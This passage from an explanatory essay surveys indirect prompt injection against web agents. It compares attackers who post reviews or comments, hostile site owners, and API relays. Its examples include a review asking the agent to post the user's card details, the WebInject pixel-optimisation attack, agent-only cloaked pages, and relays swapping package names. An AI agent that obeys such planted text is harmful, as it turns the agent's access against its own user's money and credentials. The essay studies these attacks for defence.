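# Attacks on AI agents by people who can only post content

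## How agents read pages that many people write

An AI agent is a language model that reads content and takes actions for a user, such as clicking, buying or sending. Much of what it reads comes from people its user does not know. Shoppers write the reviews on a product page, sellers write the listings, and anyone with the user's address can send an email. Some of those people may want to turn the agent against its user. An account-holder attacker is one whose only access is an ordinary account on a platform. They can post text but cannot change the site's code, alter network traffic, or tamper with the agent or its model. Whether such an attacker can do harm depends on how the agent reads a page.

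### The loop, and what the agent sees

Web agents range quite widely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts among them browsers that navigate and click for the user, chatbots that search the web and summarise what they find, and custom tools with one narrow job, such as pulling product data out of shop listings. Most of those that browse run a loop that researchers call ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it out in a few lines of code, which amount to this:

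1. The program around the model captures the current page.
2. It gives the model the user's goal, the history so far and the captured page, and the model answers with an action.
3. The program carries out that action in the browser.
4. It adds the page and the action to the history and starts again, until the task is done.

The model's input includes page text each time the model picks its next click. The input also includes the history of earlier pages, so a comment that the agent read in round two can still be there at checkout, unless the agent compresses its history.

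The captured page can be HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the markup that a site sends, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the DOM (document object model). The accessibility tree is a shorter outline of headings, links, buttons and fields that browsers prepare for assistive technology such as screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one Wikipedia home page in all three forms. A link that appears as tagged markup in the HTML becomes a number, the word "link" and a label in the accessibility tree. The agent uses the number to specify which element to act on. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that the code around the model attaches an identifier to each element, and the model answers with something like "click [1582]". An agent that works from screenshots gives the coordinates of a point on the screen instead.

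Products differ in which form of a page they mainly rely on. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the open-source framework Browser Use as reading HTML; the browsing agent in Microsoft's AutoGen as reading the accessibility tree; and OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini as reading screenshots. Many agents combine these forms. The choice affects which text reaches the agent, since one that parses the markup may read text that is off-screen or that the page hides from people.

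Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, checked this by hand on seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. All seven agents read text outside the part of the page then in view. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page kept hidden, and the other five did not. (The tests show what each agent did. They often cannot show whether an agent that ignored something was unable to see it or had merely learned to leave it alone.)

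Developers also have a reason to give agents more of the page. In the experiments in *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable models completed more tasks when they got HTML than when they got the accessibility tree, while weaker models often did worse with HTML. A fuller view of the page usually includes more text written by strangers. But an attacker who posts from an account doesn't need hidden text or a particular format, because a product review is ordinary visible text that can appear in whichever format the agent reads.

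### One page, many authors

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) sorts the text on a page, such as one that sells headphones, by four kinds of author: the site's developers, its users, "hosted parties" such as marketplace sellers, and outsiders such as advertisers.

The menu, the search box and the "add to cart" button come from the developers. The product's title and description come from the shop if it sells its own stock, and from the seller if the site is a marketplace. An advertiser wrote the sponsored box at the side. The site's software assembled the row of recommended products, though sellers may have written the titles in it. The reviews are below all this, and anyone with an account may have written them.

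*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) classifies web content as trusted or untrusted based on whether the page's owner can vouch for it. An official product description is trusted, while reviews and third-party listings that the site only aggregates are untrusted. A third-party listing may look exactly like an official one on the page.

Human shoppers use a page's layout to tell who wrote what. Reviews sit in a box under a heading, each with a stranger's name on it, so nobody mistakes one for a notice from the shop. An agent gets much weaker cues. Iqbal points out that once the page has become a string of text, an advertisement and the checkout button are both just text in it. The agent's commands also reveal little about their effects. Villa and Tan note that the same click command, with a different number in it, can complete a purchase, reply to a review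 or open an advertisement. The effect depends on which part of the page is clicked, so the command alone gives a safety check almost no information about what the click will do.

An agent that ignored everything users wrote would avoid the problem but lose much of its usefulness. For example, it has to read reviews to find the best-reviewed headphones. Fetching the reviews through the site's programming interface (API) instead of reading the page does not help. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) treats a post as untrusted however it arrives, because even a well-built API delivers hostile reviews unchanged.

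### Why a review can pass for an order

Websites have dealt with hostile posts for decades. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts program code disguised as a comment, and other visitors' browsers run it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Both attacks work by getting a machine to run data as if it were an instruction. Both can be prevented, because browsers and databases keep instructions and data apart when programmers use them properly.

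Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database query can be written so that nothing in a given field is ever treated as a command, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence are in the same prompt. David C thinks this may never be fully fixed and advises builders to limit what a misled system can do.

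Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or an outside tool. Web pages arrive under the tool tag, which is supposed to mean that the model can use the text but must never obey it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the usual order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment, which includes every web page. Chu finds that most agents in practice still treat input from the environment as highly trusted.

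*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why the tags fail. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage had. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to injected text, its output matched the role that the text imitated instead of the role on its tag. This suggests that the model represents text that sounds like a user much as it represents text that really comes from one. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

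That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the problem with better labels alone. It also suggests why a model can do well on known attacks and badly on new ones. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might resist an attack. It may identify the text as coming from a web page, which should work however the attacker phrases things, or it may only have learned to recognise a familiar trick. They think the existing evidence points to the second.

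In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form. They classified its threats and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built around GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and they found that instructions on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see them.

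Greshake and colleagues also distinguished two ways of delivering the text, either of which an attacker can use with an ordinary account. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text somewhere public, such as in a social media post, and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it to the victim, for instance by email.

### What a logged-in account adds

A planted instruction may make a chatbot give a wrong answer, but it can make an agent in the user's browser do much more, because the agent works inside accounts where the user is already logged in. All seven browser agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read pages as the logged-in user sees them, though Atlas in its agent mode could do so only if the user had logged in while in that mode.

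Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has authority that an attacker lacks and the attacker causes it to use that authority on their behalf. In a simple example from Villa and Tan, Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow on a shopping site. Eve has posted a review there containing an instruction to reply to the review with the user's card details. Eve cannot see Alice's card or get into her account. But even when every part of the site works as its developers intended, the agent may be able to get the card details and use the site's reply button to post them where Eve can read them.

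The browser's older protections do little against this attack. Sites strip executable code from posts, but Eve's review contains none, so it passes. Iqbal adds that browsers rely on a person being behind each action. They ask before a site can use the camera, and they show the site's address so that the user can notice if it is wrong. When an agent is browsing, there may be no one looking at the request or the address.

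### What a threat model specifies

Claims about attacks mean little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge, and the limits on these, including which parties the defender may trust. Chu's version covers the attacker's position (outside the system, among its legitimate users, or in its supply chain), how much the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker wants, and whether the attack is a single attempt or a long campaign. An account-holder attacker is outside the system and normally knows no more about the model than the rest of the public.

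Piet and colleagues use a similar threat model, in which the attackers are people such as commenters, reviewers, sellers and advertisers. The researchers trust the companies that run the website and the AI model, reasoning that a firm caught attacking its own customers would damage its reputation.

Papers that consider the same attackers make different assumptions about what those attackers can do. Villa and Tan assume the attacker can work out the user's task, for example through web tracking. Someone posting a product review can't track users this way but can often guess the task, since anyone reading a page of headphones is probably shopping for headphones. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* goes further and assumes that once any attacker's text enters a model, the attacker controls everything the model then produces. This is far too pessimistic as a description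 of current models, which ignore many injections, but it is a sensible assumption for a defence meant to hold with any model. Attack experiments, by contrast, measure how often particular texts worked on a particular agent, and that rate can change with the next model or a more patient attacker.

Piet and colleagues distinguish two attacker goals, control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation. In control-flow hijacking, the agent takes actions that are not part of the user's task. For example, it abandons the shopping, signs in to the user's bank and wires money to the attacker. In outcome manipulation, the agent continues the user's task but produces a different result. For example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller's planted instruction gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable one. The difference is like that between running an attacker's code and corrupting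 a value that legitimate code then uses. It matters for defence because an agent that fixes its program before it reads the page can rule out hijacking but still buy the wrong watch.

Piet and colleagues' main example is a user who asks an agent to add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart. Suppose someone writes in a review of a $2,000 pair that the agent should ignore the budget and buy that pair. Piet and colleagues count this as an attack on the agent, since it overrides the user's request. By their definitions, putting the expensive pair in the cart looks like outcome manipulation, because the agent was adding headphones to the cart anyway. If the same review also got the agent to pay for them, that would be a hijack, though a modest one, because the user never asked it to pay for anything.

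Someone could also post glowing false reviews of the second-best pair under $200, leading the agent to pick that pair. Piet and colleagues leave this case out because the same reviews could fool a person. Villa and Tan also leave it out, calling fake reviews a moderation problem for platforms that is older than web agents. That is a reasonable boundary for a paper about how to build agents, but the user still ends up with a product that a stranger chose, even if the loss is much smaller than $2,000. A defence that looks for instructions would miss planted testimony like this, which contains no instructions and works by being believed.

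## What an ordinary account holder can and cannot do

An account lets its holder change some parts of a website but not others. Two papers from 2026 draw the line in different places.

The July paper, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, uses the test mentioned earlier, which treats content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, wherever it came from. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), published in October, uses a different test. It classes a region of a page as user-generated content (UGC) if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, and as operator-controlled otherwise.

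The October test covers anything a user can influence, including things no user typed. The date on a post is user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not, because posting makes the word appear but cannot alter it. Issue counts and commit hashes (codes that identify saved changes to software) are also user-generated, although nobody could fit an instruction into one. Seip and colleagues accept this breadth because it is easier to tell whether an outsider can change a region at all than to judge whether each element could carry an attack. That second judgment is easy to get wrong. Reactions seem safe on GitHub, where users pick from eight fixed emoji, but GitLab lets users add their own. Seip and colleagues labelled 20,744 visible elements from 160 screens by hand and marked 8,515 as untrusted. About a quarter of those had no room for an injected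 instruction.

Suppose an agent is looking at a pair of headphones that a third-party seller offers on a large marketplace. The two tests sort the page like this:

| Part of the page | Can the site's owner vouch for it? | Can someone else change what it shows? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Unclear: the seller sets it, but it is not free text | Yes, the seller |
| Seller's title and photos | No | Yes, the seller |
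| Review | No | Yes, the reviewer |
| Reviewer's username | No | Yes, the reviewer |
| Star average | Yes | Yes, anyone who leaves a rating |
| Date of the review | Probably: the site's own clock supplies it | Yes, the reviewer, by choosing when to post |
| Advertisement | No | Yes, the advertiser |

The middle column mostly follows the July paper's instructions to a model for labeling the untrusted parts of pages. The model had to mark usernames and uploaded photos, but not scores and counts that the platform adds up itself. The instructions don't mention prices or dates, so those two entries are inferences.

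The clearest disagreement is over the star average, and whether it matters depends on the attack. The disagreement is harmless for indirect prompt injection, because nobody can write an instruction inside "4.6". But a seller who arranges fifty false five-star ratings can change the average, and an agent looking for the best-rated pair will rely on it. The influence test correctly flags the average. This may not help in practice, because the agent that Seip and colleagues built can normally still see short strings that match one of 24 fixed patterns, including ratings.

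Both tests rest on the honest-owner assumption that the site's operator does not attack visitors, even though people who post there may. A dishonest shop would vouch for its own hostile text. On a personal blog the author is also the operator, so by the influence test the author's posts are not user-generated. Seip and colleagues therefore treat an entire self-published page as untrusted.

### What an account allows

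Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, gave their attacker very little. On a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the attacker could open an issue (a report of a problem) and write comments. On a copy of Reddit they could write posts and comments. Other researchers allow more. Put together, an account holder's powers are roughly these:

- Post text, whether as a review, a comment, a listing or an issue.
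- Edit text. On most sites this means the holder's own, but on a wiki it includes other people's. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) puts editing a Wikipedia article alongside commenting on Reddit as something that needs no special access.
- Upload images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, describe an attack in which someone alters a product photo so that the model that captions images for the agent writes the attacker's instruction into the caption.
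- Vote and rate. The attacker that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, consider controls the ratings attached to reviews as well as the words.
- Choose a name. In one test by Seip and colleagues, an account called akim88 has the same display name, Alice Kim, as the user's real teammate. Only the username tells them apart. A long enough username can also carry a short message to a model.
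- Hide text with the site's own formatting. Evtimov and colleagues used ordinary link formatting to put an instruction at the end of a web address, after the # sign, where the server ignores it. A person sees a normal link, but an agent that clicks it then has the instruction in the address of the page it is on.
- Send emails and chat messages, and share files.

*Mind the Web* (2025) adds advertisements placed through an ad network. A text advertisement fits the list well enough because it is a short paid post, but one that runs its own code does not, since an ordinary account holder cannot post running code.

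An attacker can also do research before posting. They can put likely questions into the search engine that an agent uses and note which discussion pages keep coming up. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), the attacker publishes a software package in a public catalogue and can read every competitor's entry before writing their own. The attacker in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) needs to know only what category of service the target competes in, and aims one set of fabricated reviews at every request in that category.

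### What an account does not allow

Wang and colleagues give the fullest list of limits. The attacker they describe cannot rearrange the page, add buttons or create pop-ups. The attacker also cannot intercept network traffic, exploit a flaw in the browser or get help from the platform. The user's request, the agent's standing instructions, the payment system and the login system are all out of reach.

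The site's server also limits what an account holder can do, because it strips scripts from posts and decides what each visitor receives. A reviewer therefore cannot show people a harmless review and agents a hostile one, as a site's owner could. The platform can delete the post, close the account, or cap the length of posts and usernames, though a cap may not protect much. *Voluntary Servitude* reports earlier work in which about a dozen words, added to a page that anyone could contribute to, reached 38–51% of the research reports produced by agents that had retrieved the page.

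Researchers disagree about how much the attacker knows. The attacker in Seip and colleagues' tests cannot see the user's prompt and must rely on public facts or facts known within an organisation, such as which supplier the user buys from. Evtimov and colleagues criticised earlier work for giving attackers too much power, but their own main template includes the user's goal, though they also wrote a version without it. Someone commenting on a forum would have to guess that goal, which is harder on a general discussion page than on a product page.

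The attacker also cannot make an agent read anything. In Louck and colleagues' model, the package publisher never contacts the agent or its user and cannot control the order in which the agent retrieves entries. According to *Voluntary Servitude*, an application is vulnerable to fabricated reviews only if it reads from platforms where anyone can post, treats those posts as evidence, and turns the model's choice into a recommendation or an action. The attacker controls none of these conditions, but many shopping and research agents meet all three.

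Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark that lets the attacker insert arbitrary page elements or change the agent's instructions will report higher success rates than any real seller or reviewer could achieve. Much of the older attack research has this problem if read as evidence about account holders. Liu and colleagues sort six published attacks by who could carry them out. Three need the site's owner, because they add hidden form elements, pop-ups or altered pixels to the page, and two need only an account. The sixth uses pop-ups, emails and messages, and they classify it inconsistently, attributing it to a malicious user in their table and to the website's owner in their text. Anyone can send an email, but normally only the owner can add a pop-up, so a single success rate for that attack reveals little about what an account holder could do.

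### Hard cases

A marketplace seller controls much more of a page than a reviewer does, including the title, the photos and usually the price, but the marketplace runs the checkout and decides the layout. Liu and colleagues count an Amazon seller as a user of the site, not its owner, and both definitions of untrusted content support this. A shop that sells its own stock from its own website is an owner.

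A wiki editor can change words that someone else wrote, which the attacker in Evtimov and colleagues' tests cannot. Wikis ordinarily allow this, so the editor still counts as an ordinary account holder. The main text of a wiki page is therefore user-generated, even though it looks official. In the screens that Seip and colleagues labelled, 829 of 2,245 elements on English Wikipedia were untrusted, compared with 28 of 562 on the New York Times and none of 215 in the Python documentation.

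Someone who owns a repository on GitHub can write everything in it, from the file names to the front page. The owner is still an account holder, because GitHub serves the page, but has an unusually large space to write in. By the influence test, an agent should distrust all of it. Seip and colleagues nevertheless let their agent use GitHub as an authority for checking facts found elsewhere. They admit that someone could in principle manipulate it, but for some tasks, such as confirming which repository contains a given program, there is nowhere else to check. Their definition can be used to identify who could have tampered with a text, but not to decide whether an agent can do without it.

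A colleague who shares a file has no more technical power than a stranger, but does have inside knowledge and the user's trust. In one of Seip and colleagues' tests, the user tells the agent to ask a colleague, Mike Chen, how to set the default text editor, and then to set it. Chen's reply contains the attack. The user told the agent to rely on Chen for one fact, but this didn't give Chen permission to direct the agent in general. Seip and colleagues likewise say that naming a source in a task does not make everything from that source trustworthy.

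Stolen accounts are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues treat someone who hacks a website as equivalent to its owner, since the hacker gains the same control. By the same reasoning, an attacker with a stolen account is classified by what that account can do, so someone who steals a reviewer's account is an account-holder attacker and someone who steals the site administrator's account is a site-owner attacker. But a stolen account may come with years of honest posts and a list of contacts, which a new account lacks. Louck and colleagues exclude stolen accounts by requiring the attacker to publish under their own identity.

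A hundred fake accounts can each do only what one can, but together they can shift a star average, push a comment to the top of a page and agree with each other. Seip and colleagues use the last of these in a test where a comment recommends a malicious copy of a program and several replies back it up. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* argues that such effects are limited if a separate model call reads each review, because an attacker must then control a substantial fraction of the reviews to skew the overall verdict. That is much more reassuring for a product with 5,000 reviews than for one with a dozen. A threat model that includes ratings or reviews should therefore state how many accounts the attacker has.

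### Should this be the default attacker?

Several of these papers treat someone with an ordinary account as the main attacker that a web agent should withstand. Their reasons combine into one argument:

1. Anyone can get an account at little cost.
2. The operators of large sites have good reasons not to attack their visitors.
3. Much of the web's traffic goes to large sites.
4. So the attacker an agent is most likely to meet is someone posting on a site whose operator is honest.

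The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. These papers show that posting needs no special access, but they don't measure what an account costs. Signup requirements presumably vary, since a forum may ask only for an email address while a marketplace may check a seller's identity. A bigger problem is that anyone can also register a domain for a few dollars and control everything on it. A new hostile site lacks visitors, though, while an account on Amazon or Reddit puts the attacker's text in front of an existing audience. So low cost favours an attacker who can only post only if agents spend most of their time on large sites.

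Piet and colleagues gave a reputational reason for the second premise, and Evtimov and colleagues add another. A shop that controls its own checkout form can already collect card numbers from everyone who buys there, so it does not need to hijack an agent to get them.

Evidence from the live web seems to count against the assumption that site operators are honest and commenters are the threat. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched about half of one month's release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, 17.6% were in third-party content such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

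These figures give operators too much weight because they count instructions, and a single operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Of the 285 affected websites, 179 had instructions from the operator and 106 (37%) had them from third parties. The search method also favours operators. The researchers looked for 3,963 known phrases on public pages, so they could not have found an email, a private document or a false review that contains no instruction, all of which account holders write.

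Of the 15,387 instructions in the full collection, which includes two further sources and all kinds of author, nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. Roughly 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to expose bots, and only 13 to extract secrets. This suggests that some operators are willing to interfere with agents, even if few are trying to steal from the people who use them.

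A shop that would never steal a card number might still word its pages so that agents prefer its own brand. This would put its reputation at less risk than theft, because customers would probably not notice. The assumption that site owners are honest is therefore more convincing for theft than for manipulating what agents choose.

For the third premise, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* cites a 2024 analysis by Henrique Xavier, according to which 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. The other half goes to sites outside that group. The figure also describes web traffic in general, and agents may browse differently from people. A person shopping for headphones might visit two familiar shops, while an agent researching the same purchase may open whatever a search returns, including sites its user has never heard of. The paper proposes relying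 on the honest-owner assumption only for a list of approved sites and using weaker protections elsewhere.

The default therefore suits a shopping agent that stays on a few large marketplaces, but it is a poor fit for a research agent that follows links anywhere. The research agent has to withstand attacks from the owners of the sites it finds, as well as from account holders on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia.

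## How site owners and network attackers differ

Anyone with an account can post a false review on a shopping site. The site's owner can do that too, and can also rewrite the page around the review. Someone who controls the connection can change the page on its way to the agent, or change the model's answer on its way back. Researchers have tested all three kinds of attacker, but a success rate measured for one is weak evidence of how often the others would succeed.

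A site-owner attacker controls everything a website serves, including its code and layout. A man-in-the-middle attacker can read or alter data as it passes between the site, the agent and the model.

| | Account holder | Site owner | Man in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and layout | Only the formatting that the site allows | Full control | Full control of pages that pass through them unencrypted |
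| Serving agents a different page | No | Yes | Yes, to users whose traffic they handle |
| Trusted buttons, such as "buy" | No | Yes, on their own site | Yes on those pages; between agent and model, they can change the agent's next action directly |
| Reach | Readers of the post, on a site that may be hugely popular | The site's visitors, who may be few | Users of one connection, extension or relay |
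| Cost | An account and some time | A domain, hosting and the work of attracting visitors | A way around encryption, or a service that people choose to use |
| Traceability | The platform has the account's records and can delete the post | The host and domain registrar have records, but agent-only pages conceal the evidence | Poor if several intermediaries handle the traffic |
| Defences that can still work | Moderation, filters, marking text by author, limits on actions | Filters, lists of approved sites, limits on actions | Sound encryption, a direct connection to the model, limits enforced outside the model |

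Marking text by author fails against a hostile site owner, because the owner's text does come from the site's operator. Iqbal's defence, for example, trusts whatever the site's own responses and scripts deliver, and it excludes attackers who control the site. Limits on the agent's actions hold up better. A rule that the agent must ask its user before paying applies no matter who wrote the page, as long as the question appears in the agent's own window and not on the page.

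### Steering an agent through a page's code

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that read screenshots, which researchers now call WebInject. The attacker adds a pattern to the page that is too faint for people to notice but makes the model click wherever the attacker wants, without any written instruction. The target could be an advertisement that pays per click or a link that downloads malware.

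The attacker works in four steps:

1. They collect requests that users are likely to make on the page, details of the screens those users are likely to have, and made-up histories of earlier agent actions.
2. They choose a target action, such as a click at one point on the screen.
3. They run the agent's model themselves and adjust the pattern, over thousands of rounds, until the model is very likely to choose that action.
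4. They add code to the page that reads the pixels the browser has drawn, adds the pattern and draws the result. The original buttons stay on top but become transparent, so people can still use the page normally.

The third step is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

Σ −log Pr(a* | p, S(I + δ), H)

Here a* is the target action, I is the page's original pixels, and S converts pixels into the screenshot that the model receives. The sum covers every request p, every history H and every type of screen, and each type of screen has its own S. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

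S is the difficult part because each type of screen has a colour profile that alters the pixels before they reach the screenshot, and the standard method for solving such problems cannot work backwards through that conversion. Wang, Bloch and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate it. When they put patterns designed for screenshots into a page without allowing for the conversion, the success rate was zero.

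WebInject succeeded in 96–98% of trials against each of five open models, on 212 real pages and 500 synthetic ones. A trial counted as a success if the model's next action was exactly the target action. Pop-ups with written instructions, which also require control of the page, succeeded in 2.5% to 34.5% of trials, depending on the model and the wording.

These figures describe a single click by a small model whose parameters the attacker has. In most of the tests, the attacker also knew which type of screen the agent would use. Wang, Bloch and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, and they acknowledge that the attack may not apply to highly trustworthy sites such as Amazon, because it requires changing the site's source code. WebInject is therefore good evidence of what a hostile site owner might do to an agent built on an open model, but it provides almost no evidence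 about attacks by people who can only post reviews.

### Pages that only agents see

A site's owner controls what its server sends each visitor, so a dishonest owner can show people a harmless page and agents a hostile one. This is called cloaking, and website owners have long used it to mislead search engines.

The server first has to recognise an agent. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) reports that some agents identify themselves in the header sent with every request, while others leave traces of the software that automates their browser, connect from a data centre, or fill in a form instantly. Disguising the header may not hide an agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where seven browsing agents and some human volunteers booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from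 each other. A detector built on these signals caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. Such a detector could help honest sites manage automated visitors, but a hostile site could also use it to decide which visitors to attack.

In *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (October 2025), researchers at the security company SPLX put the résumés of five fictional job candidates on web pages and asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to score them. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI visitors a different résumé with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. Atlas gave Carter 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, Carter scored 26 and came last.

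The second test also differed from the first in that the model read downloaded files instead of live pages. But the other four candidates got the same scores both times, so the changed résumé is very probably what raised Carter's score. The false résumé contained no instructions. Anyone could upload the same exaggerations to a job board, but a human recruiter would see them there too. Cloaking lets the site owner show an honest page to a person checking the agent's work.

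Zychlinski used cloaking to get an agent to reveal a secret. People who opened a test site saw ordinary software documentation, while agents saw a request to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor handed over the key with all three models tried, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This small demonstration used 2025 models, but it led to a real action rather than just a skewed score.

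Google found something similar on the live web, although it was apparently meant as a nuisance. An instruction on one site tries to lure AI readers to a separate page that streams text without end.

### Getting between the agent and the model

Most web traffic is now encrypted in a way that also reveals tampering. Someone running the Wi-Fi in a café may be able to tell which shop an agent is visiting, but they can't rewrite the shop's reviews unless they have a certificate that falsely identifies them as the shop or the victim's device accepts certificates it should reject.

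Attackers usually find it easier to work where the data is already decrypted. A browser extension with permission to change pages can edit a page after the browser decrypts it, and a proxy can do the same if the user's device trusts its certificate. The attacker in *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) works from a browser extension, a proxy or a programming interface, and alters the user's question before it reaches the model. According to the paper, companies often use cryptographic signatures to check that a response came from a trusted model, but leave the question unsigned.

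The best evidence of real tampering concerns relays, also called API routers. A relay forwards an agent's requests to models from several companies through a single account. People use relays because they are often cheaper or offer models that are unavailable in the user's region. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why encryption does not protect traffic from the relay. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the model's provider. This makes the relay a man in the middle by design, with plain-text access to the user's request, what the agent has read, any passwords in the traffic, and the model's answer.

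A hostile relay can attack an agent without fooling the model. If the model tells a coding agent to install a well-known software package, the relay can replace the package's name with that of a malicious lookalike, and the agent will run the altered command. Training the model to ignore planted instructions cannot prevent this, because the tampering happens after the model has answered.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two relays tried to avoid detection by behaving normally until certain conditions were met. Seventeen touched cloud-computing credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet.

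They also showed that a relay can become dangerous even if its operator is honest. They set up poorly secured decoys, and traffic from 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex coding agent passed through them, exposing 99 credentials. They counted 401 sessions already running in an autonomous mode nicknamed "YOLO", where a tampered command would probably have run without anyone's approval.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much less. The researchers sent programming and set-up requests to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and none of the 3,332 responses contained a confirmed malicious insertion. Four relays returned tool calls (requests for the agent to take an action) when the researchers had switched tools off. This did not recur in a second round 11–18 days later, and it may not have been malicious.

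The two studies are compatible. If 9 relays in 428 tamper with code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The later study instead selected services with public prices that accepted a credit card or PayPal, whereas most of the earlier relays were free ones from public communities. The later test also used short, harmless requests, so it could have missed a relay that tampers only when it sees a password or a long agent session.

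Nobody seems to know how many agents use relays. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one popular relay program, but a single installation can account for many downloads.

The simplest protection is to connect directly to the model's provider. For people who need a relay, Xie and colleagues built one that handles the text inside a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. Before sending anything, the user's software checks which program is running in the enclave. The relay blocked all four kinds of attack they tested and added about six milliseconds to each request. A dishonest operator will not install it, but users can refuse relays that fail the check.

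### Who has planted instructions on the public web

Demonstrations like these don't show who attacks agents in practice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, has the best count. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Two other search services, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387.

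About 70% of that total was in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code, data intended for search engines, and the response headers a server sends before the page. Most of the rest was hidden in other ways, such as tiny text or text in the background colour, so about 87% of the total was invisible to people. The researchers found only 236 instructions in plain view when they revisited the pages in January 2026. Another 1,583 had disappeared by then, in some cases because a listing had closed, so the visible share may once have been larger.

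Site operators placed 81% of the instructions in the main crawl (9,731). But more than half of these (5,408) were in response headers, which an account holder cannot write and most browsing agents probably never read, because headers are not part of the HTML, the accessibility tree or a screenshot. Without headers, the operators' share falls to 65%. The gap is narrower still if we count websites instead of instructions, since comments and similar posts appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts.

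Many of these instructions look more like standing notices than attacks aimed at a particular victim. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and where the researchers could find copies of the pages from a year earlier, two-thirds of the copies already contained an instruction. The researchers took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the page had been reduced to plain text, which removes the clues that a line was hidden. These trials counted any summary that obeyed the instruction, so they don't show how often an agent would click or pay.

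A few site operators are plainly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that uses a fake discount and fake comments to sell supposed military glasses. The page also contains a hidden instruction for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this fooling an ad checker in actual use.

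The crawl did not capture pages that a server sends only to agents, so it missed some of the most deceptive site owners. It also missed most content behind a login, including much of social media. It therefore shows that site owners wrote most of the explicit instructions on public pages, but not which kind of attacker an agent is more likely to meet.

### Is the attacker with more control more dangerous?

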